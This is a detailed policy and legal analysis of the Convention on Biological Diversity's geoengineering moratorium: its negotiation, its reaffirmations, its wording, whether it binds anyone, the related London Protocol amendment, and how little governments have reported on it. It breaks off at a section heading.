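Two years later the parties extended this rule to all geoengineering, including methods that don't involve the sea. Interest in these methods had grown in the meantime. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report that treated sunlight reflection and carbon removal as two branches of one subject and recommended research on both. ETC Group, the organisation behind the campaign against Terminator seed, opposed all geoengineering and wanted governments to stop outdoor tests as well as deployment.

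The Convention's timetable also helped supporters of a wider rule. In May 2010 its scientific advisory body met in Nairobi to review the parties' work on climate change, which gave them a text to add the rule to. The advisers sent COP10 a draft that applied the 2008 formula to all "climate-related geo-engineering", in square brackets because they had not agreed on it. Since the formula already existed, supporters could ask why governments that had accepted precaution for adding iron to the ocean would refuse it for putting particles in the atmosphere.

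Geoengineering was a small part of the Nagoya talks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010) counted 47 decisions and more than 7,000 delegates, who were also negotiating a new protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources and a ten-year strategic plan. A small group settled the geoengineering text in late-night sessions that ETC Group attended. The chair of the climate talks described the outcome as a delicate compromise.

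Comparing the 2008 and 2010 wording, both adopted by consensus, shows what the supporters gave up to get the wider scope:

- In 2008 the parties requested compliance. In 2010 they invited governments to consider the paragraph as guidance, "according to national circumstances and priorities".
- They limited the rule to activities that may affect biodiversity, and they left out the capture of carbon dioxide at power stations and factories. Several governments had invested in that technology. ETC Group noted that some delegations thought this made the definition too narrow.
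- They replaced "coastal waters" with small studies in a "controlled setting", which gave researchers more room in one respect and less in another.
- In 2008 a global control mechanism had to exist before fertilization could begin. In 2010 the parties cited the lack of such a mechanism as a reason for holding back, and made the scientific basis and the consideration of risks the conditions for going ahead.

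The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity also asked its secretariat to study the gaps in existing regulation, and said that any future control mechanism "may not be best placed" under the Convention. So the governments that agreed to hold back geoengineering already doubted, in the same decision, that their own treaty should regulate it.

The campaigners had more to celebrate than in Nairobi ten years earlier. Third World Network's *De facto moratorium on geoengineering adopted by CBD Parties* (2010), a reprint of ETC Group's report, described a "landmark consensus decision" by 193 members. ETC Group had learned from the seed talks that a cautious paragraph could come to be treated as a moratorium if enough people called it one, and it used the word from the first day.

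Both moratoria were also easier to adopt because the United States was not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. It could not formally object to the geoengineering text in Nagoya, but that text also did not cover the United States, which was home to much of the research on sunlight reflection and was the country most likely to test the technology.

### Three reaffirmations

COP11 met in Hyderabad, India, in October 2012. In their decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed the 2010 paragraph and considered the studies they had ordered. They noted that no single method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that there were large gaps in what scientists knew about the effects on biodiversity.

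At Hyderabad, the parties listed four definitions of geoengineering, including their own from 2010, instead of agreeing on one. They said that geoengineering "may include" any of the four. Under the 2010 definition, a tree plantation large enough to harm biodiversity could count as geoengineering, because trees take carbon from the air. Another definition expressly excludes forests, and a third covers reflecting sunlight but not the other techniques. Two governments could therefore both support the moratorium but disagree about what it covered.

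The parties considered where to place a control mechanism, with options including the law of the sea, the ozone treaties and the World Meteorological Organization, but concluded that there was "no common understanding" of where it should go. They also stated that customary law, such as the general duty of states not to damage their neighbours' environment, would be an incomplete basis for global regulation. They thought rules were most needed for activities with serious effects across borders and for those in the atmosphere or on the high seas, which national regulators are least able to control.

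Governments next reaffirmed the moratorium on 9 December 2016, at COP13 in Cancún, Mexico. *UN to extend freeze on climate change geoengineering* (King, 2016) described the draft decision as advice to resist large-scale experiments until their consequences were clear. A year earlier, governments had agreed in Paris to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and some researchers had begun to argue that only geoengineering could achieve this. ETC Group (2016) presented the Cancún decision as a response to those researchers.

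The decision also noted that more research across disciplines was needed to understand how geoengineering would affect biodiversity, according to *Climate related geoengineering* on InforMEA, a UN database of treaty decisions. The parties did not say whether this research should include outdoor experiments, so both supporters and opponents of such experiments could cite the paragraph. They also recorded that "very few" governments had answered the request, first made in Hyderabad, to report what they had done to carry out the moratorium.

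The parties did not reaffirm the moratorium again for eight years. COP15 adopted new global biodiversity targets in 2022 but could not agree a decision on climate change. The parties disagreed over "nature-based solutions", meaning the use of ecosystems such as forests and wetlands to deal with climate change, and over how much more rich countries should do than poor ones. Geoengineering was not the obstacle, but it was in the same agenda item, so they could not reaffirm the moratorium until they had settled these disputes. In 2023 the scientific advisory body put its entire recommendation on climate change in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed.

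*COP16* (Fernández Pradel, 2024) is a Third World Network report on the talks in Cali, Colombia. The Pacific island states proposed text that reaffirmed the 2008 decision on ocean fertilization, the 2010 paragraph and both later decisions. It became paragraph 6 of decision 16/22, in which the COP "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation".

ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) argued that the 2024 decision went further than the 2010 one. Its wording is stronger, since in 2010 the parties had only invited governments to consider guidance. But the guidance to be implemented was the same, with the same allowance for national circumstances. The clearest gain was political. Private companies and researchers had begun or proposed outdoor tests in the 14 years since 2010, yet no party was willing to block a text telling governments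 to act on the moratorium. In a separate decision on marine life, the parties also recalled the moratorium in a passage on coral bleaching. ETC Group read this as a warning about spraying sea salt to brighten the clouds over coral reefs.

The Pacific states, led by Fiji, had also proposed a preamble paragraph that described the risk of serious and irreversible harm and expressed deep concern about "uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments". The drafting group sent it to the final plenary as agreed text, but the parties deleted it there. ETC Group blamed a veto by Saudi Arabia, which it accused of wanting geoengineering as a reason to keep producing oil. Fernández Pradel confirms the deletion but names no country, and the motive is ETC Group's interpretation.

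Whoever objected had a preamble paragraph describing the danger removed but left paragraph 6, which told governments to act. An opponent of paragraph 6 would have had to break with four earlier decisions that its own government had let pass. The preamble text was new, and a single objection was enough to remove it.

### Panama City and Yerevan

Supporters of the moratorium tried to build on the Cali talks when the scientific advisory body met in Panama City in October 2025. Campaign groups asked delegates to reinforce the precautionary approach to geoengineering. Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, reported that the parties only recalled the earlier decisions in the preamble of their draft. Delegates were occupied with other disputes, over carbon-rich ecosystems and over how closely the Convention should work with the UN climate treaty, and most of the contested text went forward in brackets.

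Money and the first review of the 2022 targets dominated COP17, held in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The governments approved all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). To reach agreement, they dropped a good deal of contested wording, including passages on harmful subsidies and on reforming the financial system, according to *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung.

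There is little evidence of what the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided about geoengineering in Yerevan. The closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), names the scientific subjects on which the parties took decisions, including synthetic biology and marine life, but does not mention geoengineering. Eight days later the HOME Alliance (2026), an international coalition against geoengineering, asked governments to uphold the "repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium at the coming climate summit. The summary of its appeal mentions no new decision from Yerevan. The parties may still have repeated the 2024 wording in their climate decision, or recalled it in a preamble as the Panama draft did.

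The moratorium did not depend on a mention, though. Like the seed moratorium, it stands until the parties agree to lift it.

### Failure at the UN Environment Assembly

The Convention's parties had concluded that rules on geoengineering might belong somewhere else. Switzerland twice tried to start work on them in the UN Environment Assembly, which directs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). All UN member states, including the United States, belong to the Assembly, and it normally adopts resolutions by consensus.

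In March 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries, including Mexico, Senegal and South Korea, proposed that UNEP assess the state of geoengineering technologies, their risks and the options for governing them. The proposal did not ban geoengineering or ask anyone to stop. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it, arguing that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, was already going to review the subject. European governments also wanted the text to mention the precautionary approach, but the United States did not. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

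Switzerland tried again in February 2024 with a draft limited to solar geoengineering, co-sponsored by Senegal. The first version would have set up an expert group on the technology's risks and opportunities. African environment ministers had called in August 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering, and African states feared that an expert group would make it look like a legitimate option. They wanted the resolution to support non-use and refer to the Convention's decisions. Colombia, Mexico, Fiji and Vanuatu took a similar position. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Japan would not accept such language. Switzerland reduced its request to collecting existing scientific information, but found no consensus even for that and withdrew the resolution.

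The American position was much the same under President Trump in 2019 and President Biden in 2024. This suggests that it came from a lasting interest in keeping options open rather than from one administration's dislike of UN environmental bodies.

Governments agreed to hold geoengineering back but could not agree to commission a report about it, for at least three reasons. First, the United States had a say in Nairobi but not in Nagoya. Second, the Assembly, unlike the Convention's COP, had no earlier decision to fall back on, so a deadlock there left nothing in place. The African states could also reasonably prefer no resolution to one that might weaken the decisions they already had under the Convention. Third, by 2024 both sides understood what a report could lead to. Opponents of geoengineering expected an expert group to prepare the ground for research programmes, while countries that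 wanted to keep the option open expected it to prepare the ground for rules.

The Assembly adopted no resolution on solar geoengineering at its next session, in December 2025. A UNEP working paper published in May 2026 found that reflecting sunlight was not currently a viable response to climate change, but called continued research under globally coordinated oversight prudent.

### Non-use or research

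In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and 15 other scholars made the strongest proposal for a replacement, an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Hundreds of academics have since signed an open letter supporting it. Governments that joined would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international institutions, including the IPCC.

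The proposed non-use agreement is narrower than the Convention's moratorium in that it leaves out carbon removal, but it is stricter in every other respect. The Convention's parties exempted small studies in a controlled setting and allowed the moratorium to end once there was an adequate scientific basis. A non-use agreement would allow neither. Its supporters argue that no system of government could manage the planet's temperature fairly, and that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Better data on particles would not answer either objection. RAFI had objected to sterile seed in the same way.

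Many climate scientists disagreed with the non-use proposal. In February 2023 more than 60 of them, including James Hansen, one of the first to warn the US Congress about global warming, signed an open letter in favour of research, including small outdoor experiments. They did not support using the technology now, because too much was uncertain. But they argued that governments might have to decide whether to use it within a few decades, and that without research they would decide without knowing enough. Other critics argue that a ban would mostly restrain open, publicly funded scientists, while a state or company willing to act in secret would carry on, and that hotter and poorer countries, which have the most to lose from warming, might one day want the option.

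In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and negotiations towards a global agreement not to deploy it, but they left room for responsible research.

A legal argument against using solar geoengineering appeared in November 2026, just as the UN climate summit in Antalya ended without agreeing its main decision. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises it. The lead author, the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, and an international group of legal, social and natural scientists argue that precaution restrains an activity until evidence shows its risks to be acceptable, and that nobody can safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering. The ecologist Wolfgang Cramer, one of the group, says that only full-scale deployment could show how the technology would affect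 the climate and ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the results.

If Cramer is right, the exit condition agreed in Nagoya can never be met, and the temporary restraint that governments adopted is in effect a permanent ban. Cramer may be right about the final proof. Volcanic eruptions provide some large-scale evidence (the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so), but an eruption is a single pulse and provides little evidence about the effects of spraying particles for decades.

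It is harder to conclude from this that governments should forbid all outdoor experiments. Releasing a few kilograms of particles to study how they clump together provides no evidence about the whole climate, but it doesn't risk altering the whole climate either. The case against such an experiment has to rest on where it might lead. Wewerinke-Singh's group makes such arguments, for example that a say in how research is governed is no substitute for the power to decide whether to use the technology. These arguments are political, and a scientist who accepts everything Cramer says about evidence could still reject them.

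The group also has to explain why precaution should rule out small studies, when the Convention's parties cited precaution in 2010 and still expressly exempted such studies. Governments have reaffirmed that text, including the exemption, three times. The strictest opponents of geoengineering therefore have a reason to seek a new agreement that would replace the moratorium's terms, although the moratorium is their best legal argument and they have to defend it in public.

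### What the repetition achieved

Each reaffirmation gave the 2010 paragraph a more recent date and the consent of another set of governments. Without the Cancún and Cali decisions, an official who wanted to permit an experiment could have dismissed it as a forgotten line from Nagoya. Small island states that had no say over who might spray particles into the sky could get their concerns into a UN decision by asking the parties to reaffirm the paragraph. The African states could cite the Convention in 2024 when they resisted the Swiss draft. Reaffirming the paragraph also required very little of the reluctant governments, which helps explain why they kept agreeing to it.

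None of the reaffirmations created a body with the power to license an experiment, inspect one or declare that the scientific basis had become adequate. In 2008 the parties had made a global control mechanism a condition for ocean fertilization. In 2013 the members of the London Protocol, the 1996 treaty that updates the London Convention, adopted binding rules for marine geoengineering, but too few states have ratified them for the rules to take effect. Governments have not begun to negotiate binding rules for sunlight reflection. In Cali the parties again invited governments to report what they had done to carry out the moratorium, twelve years after first asking in Hyderabad.

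## What do the two texts say, and whom do they bind?

Governments have reaffirmed both moratoria without rewriting either. Each is a single paragraph in a longer decision. The seed moratorium is paragraph 23 of decision V/5 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Most of that decision, which the CBD's *Agricultural biological diversity* gives in full, concerns farmland wildlife and pollinators. The geoengineering moratorium is item (w) in a list of guidance on climate change in decision X/33.

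| | Seed moratorium (2000) | Geoengineering moratorium (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Operative verb | "Recommends" | "Invites" governments "to consider" guidance to "ensure" restraint |
| Addressee | Parties | Parties, other governments, relevant organizations and processes |
| What to hold back | Approval of products containing GURTs, for field tests or for sale | Climate-related geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" |
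| Research exemption | None; laboratory and greenhouse work falls outside the paragraph | Small studies in a "controlled setting", with a specific need for data and a prior impact assessment |
| Exit condition | For field tests, data that justify testing; for sale, strict and transparent assessments, with "safe and beneficial use validated" | An adequate scientific basis, and "appropriate consideration" of the risks and social impacts |
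| Who decides that the condition is met | Not stated | Not stated |
| End date | None | None |

### Verbs and addressees

In 2010 the parties invited governments to consider guidance that they ensure no geoengineering took place. Campaigners quote "ensure", and lawyers who doubt the paragraph's force quote "invites". The lawyers' reading fits the grammar better, because "ensure" only describes what governments were invited to consider.

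The firmer wording in the CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2008) still applies to adding iron to the ocean, because item (x) of the 2010 guidance refers governments back to it. Releasing particles into the atmosphere falls under the softer 2010 wording.

The seed paragraph uses a plainer verb but covers fewer countries, since it concerns approvals "by Parties". Several nearby paragraphs address "Parties and Governments", which includes countries outside the Convention, but the parties did not use that phrase in the one paragraph that calls for restraint. This left out the United States, where the invention came from, whether or not the parties intended it.

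Both paragraphs address only governments, so seed firms, geoengineering start-ups and individual scientists cannot breach them.

### Approvals and activities

The seed moratorium applies to product approvals, which only states grant. That makes it fairly easy to follow, because most countries that grow engineered crops already require permits for field trials, and a ministry can comply by refusing them. Its weakness is that a country without a permit system has no approval to withhold, and the paragraph does not call for creating such a system. Elsewhere in the decision, the parties only urged governments to assess whether they needed new rules.

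The paragraph sets separate tests for field trials and commercial sale. A field trial needs "appropriate scientific data" to justify it. Sale requires much more, including open, strictly controlled assessments of the product's effects on ecology, society, food security and health. Governments must also have validated the conditions for its "safe and beneficial use". The word "beneficial" makes this standard demanding, because a harmless seed could still fail if it did not help farmers.

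The geoengineering moratorium applies to geoengineering activities that "may affect biodiversity", whoever carries them out. This is a low bar, but the parties did not say who judges whether an activity meets it, so a person planning a test could conclude that it would not affect biodiversity and that the moratorium does not apply. Few countries had a licensing system for releasing reflective particles, so a government that wanted to comply often had to use some other legal power, such as aviation or pollution law.

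The geoengineering paragraph sets the same test for everything larger than a small study, so a trial far too weak to change the climate needs the same "adequate scientific basis" as full deployment. The condition on risk is looser than the one for seeds, since it requires only "appropriate consideration", and a government can consider a risk and accept it. The legal scholars Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds, whom the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, quotes on this point, hold that the strongest concerns about solar geoengineering are social and political, and the paragraph requires governments only to consider those concerns.

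### "Controlled setting"

The parties never defined "controlled setting", the phrase on which the research exemption depends. It could mean only a laboratory or other enclosed space, or it could also include outdoor experiments whose effects scientists can keep within known limits.

The rest of the sentence favours the wider reading. Bench experiments do not affect biodiversity, so they would need no exemption, and requiring a "thorough prior assessment" of their environmental impact would make little sense. The parties also tied the exemption to Article 3 of the Convention, which makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment beyond their borders. That link suggests that the test is where an experiment's effects go, rather than whether it takes place indoors.

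Opponents of outdoor tests can reply that an exception to a precautionary rule should be narrow, and that the parties wrote "controlled" when they could have written "outdoor". Wind and ocean currents also make it hard to guarantee that anything released outdoors will stay where it was released. No official body interprets the phrase, so the government with authority over the experiment decides what it means.

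### An exit without a gatekeeper

Both paragraphs hold an activity back "until" certain conditions are met, but neither specifies who decides when they have been. The COP could decide, but the wording does not require it to. A national regulator could approve a trial of a sterile cotton on the grounds that the data now justified it, and maintain that it had followed the recommendation. The consensus rule stops a reluctant minority from deleting either paragraph, but it does not stop a government from deciding for itself that the conditions have been met.

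The lack of an end date favours a moratorium's supporters, who never have to win its renewal. The Convention's parties periodically retire old paragraphs, and the official text of the 2000 decision lists those they have removed, including the requests for the UN's food agency to study GURTs and for the secretariat to report on them. Paragraph 23 is not on the list, so the restraint has outlasted some of the research requests made with it. A paragraph inviting governments to carry out and share their own assessments also remains, with no deadline.

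### The footnote that defines geoengineering

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity defined geoengineering in a footnote, provisionally, "until a more precise definition can be developed". The definition covers technologies that deliberately reduce "solar insolation" or increase the storage of carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity.

"Deliberately" leaves out accidents. Sulphur from ships' funnels cooled the planet for decades by brightening clouds, but nobody burned dirty fuel for that purpose.

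The phrase "on a large scale" is harder to interpret. If only large-scale work counts as geoengineering, the moratorium never covered a test with a few kilograms of particles, and the exemption for small studies is pointless. Lawyers usually avoid a reading that makes part of a text useless. The footnote describes technologies, so it makes better sense to treat the moratorium as covering a small test of a large-scale technology, and then to ask whether the exemption applies.

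The parties also defined insolation as the solar energy that a given surface receives in a given hour. Particles in the upper atmosphere reduce it, but reflective films on the sea or on ice do not, because they send sunlight back after it has arrived. Read literally, the footnote therefore leaves out methods that make the surface more reflective, which are usually classed as geoengineering. It also leaves out thinning high cirrus clouds, which would cool the planet by letting more heat escape. The parties can hardly have meant to exclude these methods, and two of the four definitions they listed at Hyderabad are broad enough to include them.

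The exclusion for carbon capture covers only fossil fuels, which has odd results. A coal plant that captures its emissions is exempt from the moratorium. If the operator burns wood chips instead, using the same equipment, pipeline and storage site, the moratorium covers the project, at least if it is large enough to affect biodiversity. This is because the wood took its carbon from the air. Machines that filter carbon dioxide directly from the air are covered for the same reason.

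This part of the definition now fits poorly with climate policy, because many climate plans count on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Carnegie Endowment puts current removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, mostly through new forests. It also reports that the European Union has a certification scheme to encourage investment in carbon removal but takes a precautionary approach to reflecting sunlight. The 2010 paragraph does not distinguish between the two methods. The EU and its members are parties to the Convention, and they can defend treating the methods differently only by relying on words such as "large scale" and "national circumstances".

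A dispute could also arise over large weather-control projects. Analysts usually do not count cloud seeding as geoengineering because its effects are local and brief. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's Sky River project, which aims to increase rainfall across the country, is big enough for some analysts to reconsider. The footnote still would not cover it, because the project is not meant to dim sunlight or store carbon.

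### Can a COP decision bind?

The Convention does not expressly give its COP the power to make binding decisions, so anyone who claims that the moratoria are legally binding has to explain how they can bind without such a provision.

Both texts use the verbs of advice. They are formally "decisions", while the Convention's scientific advisers issue only "recommendations", but this is weak evidence that they bind anyone, because the COP adopts nearly everything as a decision, including its thanks to Kenya for hosting the Nairobi meeting. Jesse Reynolds and Daniel Bodansky, prominent legal scholars of geoengineering, both treat the 2010 paragraph as non-binding. Governments described it likewise when the members of the London Protocol adopted new rules in 2013, noting in the preamble that the Convention's decisions had "invited Parties" to ensure restraint.

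ETC Group (2024) stresses that governments adopted the 2008 decision on ocean fertilization "by consensus of all Parties". There is a respectable legal argument that this consensus matters. Under the law of treaties, interpreters must take into account any agreement among all the parties about what their treaty means, even if the parties never ratified that agreement. The International Court of Justice applied a version of this rule in 2014, when it ruled against Japan's whaling in the Antarctic. It accepted that recommendations adopted by consensus or unanimously could help interpret the whaling treaty, but it gave little weight to those that Japan had not supported. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court confirmed that COP decisions can have this effect if they express real agreement on a treaty's meaning.

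Such a decision has to interpret a provision of the Convention. For geoengineering, the best candidate is Article 14, which the 2010 paragraph cites and which covers the assessment of projects that could seriously harm biodiversity. For seeds, it is Article 8(g), on controlling the risks of engineered organisms. If the parties had agreed that a proper assessment under Article 14 rules out geoengineering for now, a government that went ahead would be breaking the treaty itself.

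But an invitation to consider guidance is a strange way to state what a treaty requires. A government's silence may mean only that the text places no burden on it. Adopting a recommendation four times doesn't make it a requirement, and may even count against the argument, since the parties had several chances to say "shall" and never did.

Some lawyers think that asking only whether COP decisions are binding is too narrow. Jutta Brunnée's *COPing with Consent* (2002) argued that these decisions can shape what states do without their formal consent, and that international law should take account of how the decisions gain that influence. Ralph Bodle, a German lawyer, led a legal study that the Convention's secretariat commissioned for the Hyderabad meeting. It found that the 2010 paragraph was not worded as binding but mattered because of the wide agreement behind it.

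The strongest argument for a legal duty rests on customary international law, not on the COP. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, and it requires them to take care that activities under their control do not seriously damage the environment elsewhere. In the classic case, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had done to farms in the United States. The 2025 climate opinion applied this duty to the climate system. *Climate Governance under the London Convention and Protocol* (2025), from the Sabin Center, a climate law centre at Columbia University, treats prevention and precaution as the two basic guidelines for ocean geoengineering.

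A government that allowed large-scale spraying would have to show that it had taken due care. The moratorium would make that difficult, because some 190 states have said repeatedly that the scientific basis is missing. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh's precautionary case for non-use goes further.

But the duty covers only serious harm, and a small test causes none. A country suffering deadly heat could argue that climate change is the greater harm and that spraying would reduce it. Baum (2025), in *The International Law of Geoengineering*, describes the same tension in ocean geoengineering. An international tribunal has held that states must limit greenhouse gas emissions, without specifying how, and some ocean techniques might help them do so. Baum finds "scant international law" governing these techniques and thinks the existing rules work poorly for both controlling and researching them.

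The argument is weaker still for sterile seeds. The main fear was that farmers would come to depend on seed companies, which is not a harm that crosses borders. Pollen and traded grain do cross borders, but a neighbouring state would have to show that they caused serious environmental damage.

No international court has ruled on either paragraph. If one did, it would probably treat the 2010 text as evidence of what a careful government does, and the 2000 text as little more than advice on running a licensing system.

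### The United States outside the Convention

The United States came close to joining the Convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved it in 1994 by 16 votes to 3, but the full Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, never voted on it.

The United States never joined the Convention, so it cannot be held to an agreed reading of that treaty, and the seed moratorium is not addressed to it. The US Department of Agriculture, co-owner of the original patent, also grants permits for field trials of engineered crops, and no international text recommended that it refuse them. Delta and Pine Land could in principle have sold sterile cotton at home while every party to the Convention kept it out. But an American company needs foreign regulators to approve its seed before foreign farmers can plant it.

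The geoengineering moratorium does address "other Governments", so the United States is among those invited to consider it. That invitation has little practical value. Foreign regulators also offer less protection than they do with seed, because particles that an American aircraft released in American airspace would spread around the world without passing through customs. The customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad is the main legal rule that would apply.

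Joining the Convention on Biological Diversity would not by itself make a COP decision that only recommends or invites enforceable in American courts. In 2006 a US appeals court considered decisions about exemptions for a pesticide, made by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which the United States had ratified. The court held that such decisions were political commitments, which American judges could not enforce unless Congress or the responsible agency had written them into domestic law.

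### The binding rule that has not taken effect

Governments have tried once to write binding rules for geoengineering, in the 2013 amendment to the London Protocol. Because they meant to be bound, they used the word "shall", which appears in neither Convention paragraph. Under the amendment, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office laid before the British parliament in *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2014), members "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed activity unless the list provides for a permit.

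Ocean fertilization is the only activity on the list. The members defined it by its main purpose, stimulating the growth of plankton and other organisms at the base of the food chain, and excluded conventional fish farming and artificial reefs. The amendment forbids ocean fertilization except for legitimate scientific research, which needs a permit from a national authority. Listing an activity puts it under the ban, and the amendment's rule doesn't cover unlisted activities, as the Sabin Center's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains. The IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a guide from the UN shipping agency that looks after the treaty, describes the reverse, calling the list a "positive list" of methods that may proceed.

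A scientist who wanted to add iron to the sea would go through these steps:

1. Show that the study would answer a real scientific question that other methods could not reasonably answer, submit it to peer review, and commit to publishing the results.
2. Show that the money is in place and that no financial gain will come directly from the experiment.
3. Predict the effects on marine life and human health, including any effects across borders. If there is too little information for this, the authority may not issue a permit.
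4. Consult the countries that the experiment might affect. The authority should seek the consent of those with an interest in the area, and it should consider advice from independent international experts.
5. Monitor the site under conditions that the authority reviews and can tighten or revoke, with the permit and assessment made public.

Unlike the Convention's paragraphs, this procedure specifies who decides and what counts as research. Under the Convention, good enough evidence could justify deployment, but a member bound by the amendment could not allow commercial fertilization, whatever the evidence, until governments changed the list.

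The rule against financial gain has become the most awkward part. The *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the body that protects the north-east Atlantic, counts more than fifty start-ups working on removing carbon through the ocean, some of which sell carbon credits in advance. In the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* (2025), the treaty's members agreed to work towards a common interpretation of the rule. The rule allows later income from patents, but it is unsettled whether a credit sold on the strength of an experiment is a direct gain, and a lot of money depends on the answer.

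The market has also moved away from the one listed technique. OSPAR reports that recent growth has come from making seawater more alkaline, so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and from growing seaweed or sinking plant matter. None of these is listed. The members' Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024) proposed a draft resolution on regulating marine geoengineering. Ocean Visions' *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024), from a US organisation that promotes ocean-based climate work, urged governments not to act on it because it would add carbon-removal techniques to the list. A year later the members were still working on a draft and, according to Dixon (2025) in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, debating whether they could amend an amendment that was not yet in force.

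The amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the Protocol's members, or 37 of 55, have accepted it. Dixon counted nine acceptances in November 2025, from Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. OSPAR's 2026 report still gives nine. Three of the nine came in the year before Dixon's count. At that pace, the remaining 28 would take more than nine years, and at the average pace since 2013, nearly forty.

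The number of ratifications the amendment needs can also rise as more countries join the Protocol. The members have a plan to win more ratifications of both the Protocol and the amendment, but a fifty-sixth member would raise the threshold to 38. If that country ratified the Protocol without the amendment, the amendment would be one ratification further from entering into force.

Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that had accepted it. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, a treaty database entry on an earlier amendment, sets out this rule. The United States is a member of the older London Convention but has not ratified the Protocol. Six of the nine accepting states belong to OSPAR, but the iron-poor waters that interest fertilization companies lie elsewhere, mainly in the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific. The amendment would also cover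 an accepting state's ships and any ship that loads its cargo in that state's ports, but a company could choose another flag and another port, as Planktos proposed to do in 2007.

In the meantime, the Protocol's members rely on their non-binding resolutions of 2008 and 2010 and, according to the IMO, encourage one another to use the amendment's assessment rules. Some have already put rules into national law, as the Netherlands did with a 2018 act. Germany bans all marine geoengineering except research on ocean fertilization, and is now revising its law to allow research on other techniques.

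## Who checks whether the moratoria are kept?

Nobody is responsible for checking. The Convention's parties did not provide for inspectors, a register of projects or a penalty in either text. The 2010 research exemption requires a "thorough prior assessment" of each small study, but researchers do not have to send the assessment to anyone. A government that ignored either paragraph would risk criticism at the next COP only if somebody had noticed. Existing checks rely on voluntary reports, a review procedure written under a different treaty, national permit and notice laws, and campaigners who read public records.

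### Two requests for reports

At Hyderabad in 2012, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited one another to report what they had done to carry out the geoengineering moratorium. The secretariat wrote to all of them on 12 November 2013, in *Follow-up to decisions X/33 and XI/20* (2013), to ask what general measures each country had taken and how it dealt with the exemption for small studies, including any specific cases. Replies were due by 15 February 2014.

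Estonia and the United Kingdom answered, and a French research foundation sent a paper. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report on Issue in Progress* (2014) therefore counted replies from two parties. A year later the secretariat counted three because it treated the foundation's paper as France's reply, although the French government's cover note, *Notification 2013-102*, described the paper as information and not an official position.

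On 12 February 2015 the secretariat asked governments again in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Follow-up to decisions X/33 and XI/20* (2015), citing the low number of replies and setting a deadline of 15 April. This time the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia responded. Over both rounds, only five of more than 190 countries replied.

The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity summarised the replies for the scientific advisers' meeting in November 2015:

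- Estonia had no large-scale studies under way, and any project with significant environmental effects would need an assessment under its general environmental law. It did not mention small studies, which were the subject of the second question.
- The United Kingdom sent the fullest reply. It listed the planning and marine licences that a project might need, along with publicly funded research, some of it on how to govern geoengineering. In 2015 it confirmed that this was still its position.
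- France reported that no small-scale studies had taken place there as of January 2014. French scientists were studying parts of the ocean that receive iron naturally. In 2015 France sent the same note again, with a report on geoengineering methods.
- Canada pointed to its support for the 2013 amendment to the London Protocol and its part in an international project that compares climate models of geoengineering.
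- Bolivia stated that nobody should use geoengineering technologies, because they violate the rights of Mother Earth.

Most of this describes laws and research that would have existed without the moratorium. The summaries do not mention any government refusing a project because of the 2010 paragraph or applying the research exemption. The most important disclosure was Canada's, in answer to a separate question about effects on biodiversity. It mentioned three iron releases off its Pacific coast in 2012, which it had not authorised and was still investigating.

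At Cancún in December 2016, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a sentence the advisers had drafted, noting that "very few Parties responded". They invited the others to report "where relevant", which let any government that thought it had nothing relevant to report stay silent. Silence could mean that a country had no projects, had not looked for any, or had some but preferred not to discuss them. If every party had to reply, even just to write "none", the secretariat could at least tell a country with no projects from one that had not answered.

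Janos Pasztor, who then led a project on governing geoengineering, told King that countries had not reported "because they are not talking about it". Andrew Light, a former US climate official, thought governments had to make reporting normal before they could discuss rules, and that this should come before anyone authorised experiments outside the laboratory.

The replies were also unrepresentative, because the two governments that answered the first letter, the United Kingdom and Estonia, were among the few willing to bind themselves anyway. The United Kingdom was the first country to accept the binding 2013 amendment (Maritime Professional, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016), and Estonia accepted it later.

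### The one formal review

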